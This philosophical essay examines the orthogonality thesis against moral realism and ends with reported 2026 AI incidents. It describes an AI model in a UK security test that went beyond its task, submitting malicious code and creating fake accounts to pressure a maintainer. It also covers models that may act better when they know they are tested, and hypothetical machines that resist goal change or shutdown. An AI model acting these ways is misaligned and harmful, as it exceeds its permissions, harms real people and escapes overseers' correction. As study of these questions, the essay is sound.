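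A paperclip maximizer would also have a reason to protect its goal. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he could foresee that he would then kill people. Likewise, the machine would refuse to rewrite itself to care about human welfare, since that would mean fewer paperclips. But this explains only why it would not choose to change. If moral knowledge motivates by itself, it could change an agent that never agreed to the change, much as a persuasive book can change a reader who would have preferred to keep her old opinions. The paperclip maximizer's safest course would then be to avoid learning the moral truths.

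Bostrom replies that an intelligent machine could lack a faculty needed to comprehend moral truths, but such a machine might have difficulty achieving its goals. People would resist a plan to turn the world into paperclips, so the machine would have to predict what they would do. Moral beliefs guide much of human behaviour, and an agent that could not comprehend morality would predict that behaviour badly. If comprehending moral truths also motivates an agent to act on them, a machine that understood people well enough to defeat them would no longer want to. Bostrom's reply would then cover only goals that people would not notice in time, or machines already so powerful that resistance did not matter.

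The objection shows that lacking a faculty could put a machine at a practical disadvantage. But to predict people, a machine needs to know only what they believe about right and wrong, not whether those beliefs are true.

### Designers and Oracles

Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, sets aside the dispute about moral realism and asks what someone who rejects the orthogonality thesis must believe about engineering. He mainly argues against the convergence thesis, which holds that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. He says this thesis sounds plausible when stated as the claim that all "rational beings" would follow the same morality, but ridiculous when stated as the claim that all highly efficient algorithms would accomplish the same task.

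Suppose some designers have an immoral goal and suspect that their machine will converge on morality. They will do everything they can to prevent this, starting by programming the machine not to care about morality. A believer in convergence has to say that such designers would fail for the vast majority of goals, even with full warning, and that a machine improving itself step by step would fail to preserve its own goal. Armstrong also asks why these failures should all lead to the same goal. If designers cannot give their machines the goals they intend, accidents and faulty code might produce a wider range of goals.

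A realist who accepts step 4 can answer that the designers are attempting something impossible, like building a brilliant mathematician that believes 2 + 2 = 5, and that their failures converge because the moral truth is the same for every machine. Armstrong's argument does not refute this position, but it shows how demanding the position is. The realist must hold that nobody could devise a way to stop superintelligences from becoming moral, not just that they usually become moral. Armstrong concedes that his argument is weaker against the more modest claim that superintelligences cannot have goals in some large categories.

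His other example is the Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a proposed policy would lead to. Suppose someone connects an Oracle to an AI of human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The weaker AI asks what each of its options would cause and picks the one that yields the most paperclips. Together the two form a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who thinks such a maximizer can't exist must therefore think that nobody can build an Oracle. But every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and it would be strange if this ability disappeared whenever the goal changed.

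The realist's best answer is that the Oracle would also know the moral truths, and would refuse to help or would lie. That may be right about an Oracle that knows everything. But the paperclip-seeking AI needs answers only about things like factories, metals and human behaviour, and never has to ask what is right. The realist would have to show that no device could predict these things superbly without learning ethics.

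### Yudkowsky's paperclips and pebbles

Yudkowsky's case for the thesis in Arbital begins with an alien who credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. We would estimate how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and search for a policy that produces a lot. A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake has to solve the same two problems, so it could be at least as good at making them as we would be. Yudkowsky says this would be false if the machine needed some defect in its ability to reflect, to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that defect limited its intelligence.

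A realist might object that a decent person would turn down the money if the best way to make paperclips was to melt down a city. But she would already have worked out that the plan would succeed when she refused it, so her moral knowledge would change what she did without making her worse at planning. The alien's offer is therefore good evidence that planning for paperclips requires no moral mistake, though it does not settle whether a planner who knew the moral truths could ignore them.

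Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip-maximizing machine chooses its actions only by how many paperclips it expects them to produce. It does not disagree with us about the value of human life, and may know that value, but what is morally better plays no part in how it chooses.

Yudkowsky rejects "universalist moral internalism", his name for the view that what is right must, by definition, motivate every mind that understands it. He does not deny that there are moral truths, and Arbital explicitly separates the orthogonality thesis from moral relativism. Watching a paperclip maximizer at work would teach us which actions lead to paperclips, but nothing about whether paperclips are as worthwhile as people. Someone could save universalist internalism by insisting that the machine does not truly understand rightness, even if it predicts with great accuracy everything that humans will say about it.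 Like the internalism that Dung discusses, this would not change what the machine can do.

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is a parable about a species whose great passion is to sort pebbles into correct heaps, although its members cannot say what makes a heap correct. A reader can work out that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, such as 23 or 29. An early leader proclaimed that heaps of 91 were correct, but later generations came to see that they were not, since 91 is 7 times 13. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 until a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, the prime factors of 1,957.

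The pebble-sorters are about to build artificial intelligence. Most of them are sure that a superintelligence would immediately see that a heap of 8 was incorrect, and that a machine built to make heaps of 91 would rewrite itself to prefer 101 or 103. They are right that it would recognise the primes. As one commenter pointed out, if they programmed it to make correct heaps, it would never make a heap of 8. But the motive would then come from the programming, and a paperclip maximizer could know everything about prime numbers without having any interest in pebbles.

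The story also includes relativists, who warn against building the AI and hold that nothing makes a heap of 91 really incorrect. They are wrong about 91, which is not prime whatever anyone thinks, so the warning does not depend on relativism. A realist can reasonably object that the comparison is unfair, because suffering gives everybody a reason to relieve it, whereas a number's being prime gives nobody a reason to build a heap of that size. But a machine might have that reason to relieve suffering and still not be moved by it.

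### Parfit on reasons that move nobody

Parfit gives step 4 less support than he seems to. He believes in moral truths and thinks that beliefs can motivate without help from an independent desire, but much of *Normativity* argues that philosophers confuse normative force, which a consideration has when it counts in favour of an act, with motivating force, which it has when it actually moves someone. "Even if moral truths cannot affect people," he writes, "they can still be truths." Bernard Williams imagined a man who mistreats his wife and whom no amount of informed and rational deliberation would change. Williams found it obscure what anyone could mean by saying that this man nevertheless has a reason to treat her better. Parfit answers that her unhappiness does give him such a reason, even if nothing will ever make him respond to it.

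Parfit also agrees with Williams that it is unrealistic to hope for moral truths that could not fail to motivate us. Step 4 expresses that hope, so he could accept only a qualified version of it. Someone in a burning building may conclude that she should jump, since nothing else will save her life, and still not jump. Parfit considers this a failure of practical rationality, because a fully rational person always tries to do what she concludes she has most reason to do. Step 4 would then apply only to fully rational knowers. It would also need the premise that everyone has most reason to do what morality requires. Parfit notes that some believers in such reasons reject this premise.

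Adelstein's appeal to the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays depends on the same qualification, since only a fully rational person would be sure to lose the indifference. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, but points out that the man could still be superb at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. A paperclip maximizer that knew the moral truths and ignored them might be irrational by Parfit's standard and still have every skill it needed to carry out its plans.

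## Whether a mind that ignores moral reasons is fully intelligent

### From reasons for belief to reasons for action

A paperclip maximizer that ignored the moral truths could still be a superb physicist, and realists can use this against the orthogonality thesis. Suppose the machine has planned its factories around a cheap alloy, and a laboratory test shows that the alloy cracks under load. The machine would make more paperclips if the alloy held, but it concludes that the alloy cracks because the evidence supports this. It responds to reasons for belief regardless of what it would like to be true. The realist can then ask why it couldn't respond to reasons for action too. The realist can add that a mind that responds to reasons for belief but not to moral reasons is less than fully intelligent.

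Cuneo argued that if epistemic facts exist, moral facts do too. The argument against the orthogonality thesis adds the inference that if epistemic and moral reasons both exist, a mind can respond to both.

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can reply that accurate beliefs serve almost any goal, so the machine doesn't need to be sensitive to categorical reasons. If Cowie is right about evidential support, the machine may only be tracking what is probable.

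This reply needs some revision. A machine cannot start following evidence by working out that doing so is useful, since working that out already requires following evidence. At some point it must respond to evidence without any further motive. But designers or a training process can build in that response, and there is reason to do so, because machines without it fail at almost every task. The usefulness of accuracy then explains why capable machines respond to evidence, even if no machine ever thinks about that usefulness. The realist needs a similar explanation of why capable machines would come to respond to moral reasons, and the comparison with belief does not provide one.

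### Minds that no argument can move

Yudkowsky (2008), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, denies that any argument could persuade every possible mind. The claim that a given argument persuades every mind that can be specified in a trillion bits or less has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false. If one of these minds has a transistor that outputs +3 volts when it accepts the argument, engineers could build an almost identical mind with a mechanism that sets the output to −3 volts at that moment, so that the second mind does not accept it.

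Yudkowsky rejects the idea that every machine contains a reasonable ghost that reads the machine's code and would overrule it on hearing a valid argument. He says that the code is all there is, and that a mind stripped of all its assumptions would be a rock, not an ideally open-minded philosopher.

Some people think moral realism is refuted by the fact that no moral argument would persuade every possible mind. Chris Hallquist (2013), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, points out that the same is true of arguments in subjects whose objectivity few people doubt. Some possible minds do not accept modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "if A then B" and "A". In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise imagines someone who accepts the premises of an argument but refuses the conclusion. If we add a premise saying that the conclusion follows, this person can accept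 that too and still refuse the conclusion.

Other possible minds believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. They take the past failures of this way of reasoning as evidence that it will work next time. Still others never learn from what they observe. For example, a mind might be certain that a monkey filled an urn by choosing each ball independently, with a one-in-four chance of red. After drawing three red balls in a row, it would still put the chance of another at one in four. Hallquist concludes that the possibility of minds unmoved by moral argument does not make ethics a matter of opinion, just as the possibility of these minds does not make physics one.

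The parity removes an objection to moral realism, but it also commits the realist to the possibility of minds that no moral argument would move. The orthogonality thesis also requires that some of these possible minds be highly intelligent. One of Hallquist's commenters saw this as the point in dispute, and distinguished arguments that would convince any mind from arguments that would convince any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. No subject has arguments of the first kind, but physics plausibly has arguments that would convince every sufficiently intelligent mind.

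A mind that expects the opposite of whatever has happened before could not plan a bus journey, so we can refuse to call it a superintelligence without mentioning ethics. The paperclip maximizer passes every practical test of this kind. Another commenter asked why its failure to reach true conclusions about morality should not also count as insufficient sanity, and was told that it knows what is moral and doesn't care. The realist can insist that not caring is itself a defect of intelligence, but the analogy with science does not establish this. Hallquist also notes that some minds could get along well in general while being irredeemably crazy on particular questions. Even if indifference to morality is a mistake, a mind may be able to make it and still be very capable.

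### The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays

Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference seems to reason well but still make a mistake. He minds pain on a Tuesday while he feels it, but on any other day he would rather face agony on a coming Tuesday than the mildest pain on a Wednesday. He need not have any false beliefs. He can know that the agony will be just as bad as it would be on any other day, and that when it comes he will wish he had chosen differently.

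A man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays might book an operation without anaesthetic for next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. If he planned well, he would also arrange things so that he could not cancel on Tuesday morning. He may be irrational, but he is still intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom uses this narrow sense because it is the relevant one for predicting what a system will do, and because a system could fall short of many standards of rationality or morality and still be very powerful.

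Adelstein, in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, objects that instrumental rationality is just part of general rationality. He sees no more reason to expect an AI to have only the instrumental part than to expect one that reasons well about everything except black holes. Like Parfit, he thinks evolution gave us a general ability to reason, and he adds that this ability lets us see that Future-Tuesday-Indifference is irrational. A general reasoner built for another purpose might see this too.

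The comparison with black holes is weaker than it looks. Someone who reasons well about gravity and stars will find it hard to be wrong about black holes without contradicting something else they believe, whereas the man's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays contradicts none of his beliefs. He also already minds future pain on the other six days, and pain on Tuesdays while he is feeling it, so a friend could ask him to extend that concern to future Tuesdays. The example makes it plausible that reasoning can even out someone's existing concerns, but it gives much less support to the claim that reasoning could give a paperclip maximizer a concern it lacks.

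### Two senses of "intelligence"

Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence may create a problem for the standard argument for AI risk. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and concludes that such an AI could threaten humanity's existence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) argue that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim about losing control relies on general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human cognitive abilities raised to a higher level, while the orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence. They think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but that the conclusion then does not follow.

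Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. In the familiar scenario of a dangerous chess computer, the machine realises that it needs electricity and that killing all humans would be the safest way to win. To reach that conclusion, it must look beyond the chessboard, as a general would. They ask why it would stop before considering whether winning at chess is worth so much.

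Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. In the risk argument, this machine can have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and can even plan to kill everyone, but it apparently cannot think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Someone might say that the machine cannot reflect on its goals, would not do so, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon answer that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision, so a defender of orthogonality needs a substantial argument that a superintelligence would not.

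Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since humans can, and it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, since that is what having a goal means. He is unsure how often it would reflect. But a machine whose goal is to make paperclips needs a criterion to judge whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. While it is deciding, its criterion is still the number of paperclips, so it would normally keep its goal.

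Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the paperclip maximizer and every paperclip it finds, but offer to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The machine would then rewrite its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. AlphaGo+++ could consider any thought a human can, but greater intelligence makes it harder to accept a false one, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing all humans has no negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, and the machine is right to reject the thought that it does.

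This argument about AlphaGo+++ defines value by the machine's own goal, which a realist will not accept. Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the full realist position, that there are moral truths and that any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn and obey them. He doubts this position but concedes that, if true, it would defeat most of his reasoning. For example, he had argued that an AI which gave up paperclips for something worthier never had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this assumes stable final goals of that kind are possible, which is part of what he was defending.

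Müller and Cannon are right that a machine capable of taking over the world would need something like the general's breadth of view. But it could use that breadth only to make paperclips, and both premises of the risk argument could be about such a machine. Dung adds that being able to reconsider a goal does not give a machine a motive to change it. Müller and Cannon themselves consider a machine that has moral insight without moral motivation. They say that this possibility raises hard questions and that anyone who relied on it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. That may be so, but such a machine is much of what people worried about AI fear.

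### Philosophical ability and self-improvement

In the discussion under Armstrong's paper, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested how capability and goals might be linked. An AI might be unable to improve itself beyond some level without philosophical ability, roughly the ability to solve confusing problems that nobody can easily formalise. The same ability might reliably lead an agent to decide that one particular goal is the right one. If both are true, every AI above that level would share the goal. Dai claimed only that nobody knows enough about how philosophy works to rule this out.

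Armstrong agreed, but answered that calling the possibility likely would also require such knowledge. He then asked why the suggestion was any more plausible for philosophical ability than for mathematical ability. The reply was that thinking about decision theory, the study of how to choose given one's beliefs and goals, resembles thinking about what goals to have, because both concern what one ought to do. The minds we know that improve their decision theory by philosophical reasoning also tend to choose their goals that way. Philosophers also dislike arbitrariness, and the ultimate philosopher might find every goal arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain.

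Armstrong raised three objections to a related argument of Dai's, that since some ways of doing philosophy are objectively worse than others, one may be objectively best:

- Some systems of mathematical axioms are contradictory and therefore inferior, but it does not follow that one system is best.
- Much philosophical progress consists in working out what follows from assumptions, as in mathematics.
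- All the progress seems to concern how to make better decisions given a goal, and none of it how to have better goals.

He accepted that Dai had given an argument and that it provided some small evidence. The argument at least explains why a capable machine might come to respond to reasons about ends, which the comparison with belief did not. But humans are the only minds we have long watched doing philosophy, and they start with many conflicting and unclear desires. A machine with one definite goal may have no use for philosophy about what to want, even if it needs philosophy to improve how it chooses.

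### Moral by default

A realist can also drop the claim that superintelligence guarantees morality and hold instead that capable systems will usually become moral unless someone prevents it. The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), whom Dung discusses, suggests a reason. Learning to respond to what matters for belief and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. If so, sensitivity to ethical considerations would be "not easily removed without serious impairment" of general intelligence and problem-solving. Railton's evidence includes cognitive deficits in psychopaths.

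This would not refute the orthogonality thesis as stated but, as Dung notes, it would undermine much of the case for worrying about superintelligence. He replies that Railton's evidence is about moral abilities. A machine might have to become excellent at moral reasoning to excel at anything else, and still not be motivated to act morally. To threaten the thesis, someone would have to show that certain problem-solving abilities require particular final goals.

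Dung thinks that current AI research suggests the opposite. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to get as much reward as possible, and the people training it decide what earns reward. Almost any reward will work if the system gets it often enough to learn from it. A large and sophisticated model can learn to pursue something as simple as the score in a video game. Some systems have become very good at collecting points by going in circles forever, which serves no further purpose.

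These examples are good evidence that skill at a particular task is compatible with many different goals. But a video game requires very little understanding of other people, and Railton's claim is about general intelligence. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only some rewards could, general ability would limit the goals a system could have. He is also unsure how far the argument extends to systems trained in other ways. The evidence from psychopaths is also inconclusive, because the link between moral and general learning may come from how human brains develop.

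### What AI models did in 2026

GPT-4, an earlier AI model, could discuss morality as coherently as any other subject, and Adelstein counted this in favour of his view. A security test in July 2026 showed that such talk may tell us little about conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, though no real-world harm resulted.

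Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. This resembles the amoralist, who gives the right moral answers and ignores them. But the model also often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in July when they were real, and its grounds were invalid. If it believed this, it may not have knowingly done wrong. It may instead have failed to base its beliefs on the evidence, which the realist's argument assumed a capable machine would do.

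A superintelligence might reason better than this, though it is unclear whether better reasoning would have stopped the attack. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they knew they were being tested. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that models become more moral as they become more capable.

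An experiment at Anthropic is more encouraging for the realist. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on fictional dilemmas that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining such chances reduced its misconduct rate from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included more of the assistant's reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

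Training the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas worked even better. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice matched the result of 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. Training on it also improved the model's behaviour on a broader assessment.

Ethical reasoning thus changed what the model did, even in situations unlike those in its training. But Anthropic chose the reasoning. Claude rewrote the sample advice to fit the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate of misconduct was 19%. The experiment does not show whether equally careful training in bad reasoning would have produced bad conduct, as the orthogonality thesis would suggest. The model also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A moral truth would not depend on the name, so the model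 may have been learning to play a character.

Both models had learned from human writing, which is full of moral concerns, and neither was a superintelligence that had worked out the moral truths for itself. A realist can still say that Mythos 5 understood too little, and a defender of orthogonality can say that the older model became better behaved because people trained it to.
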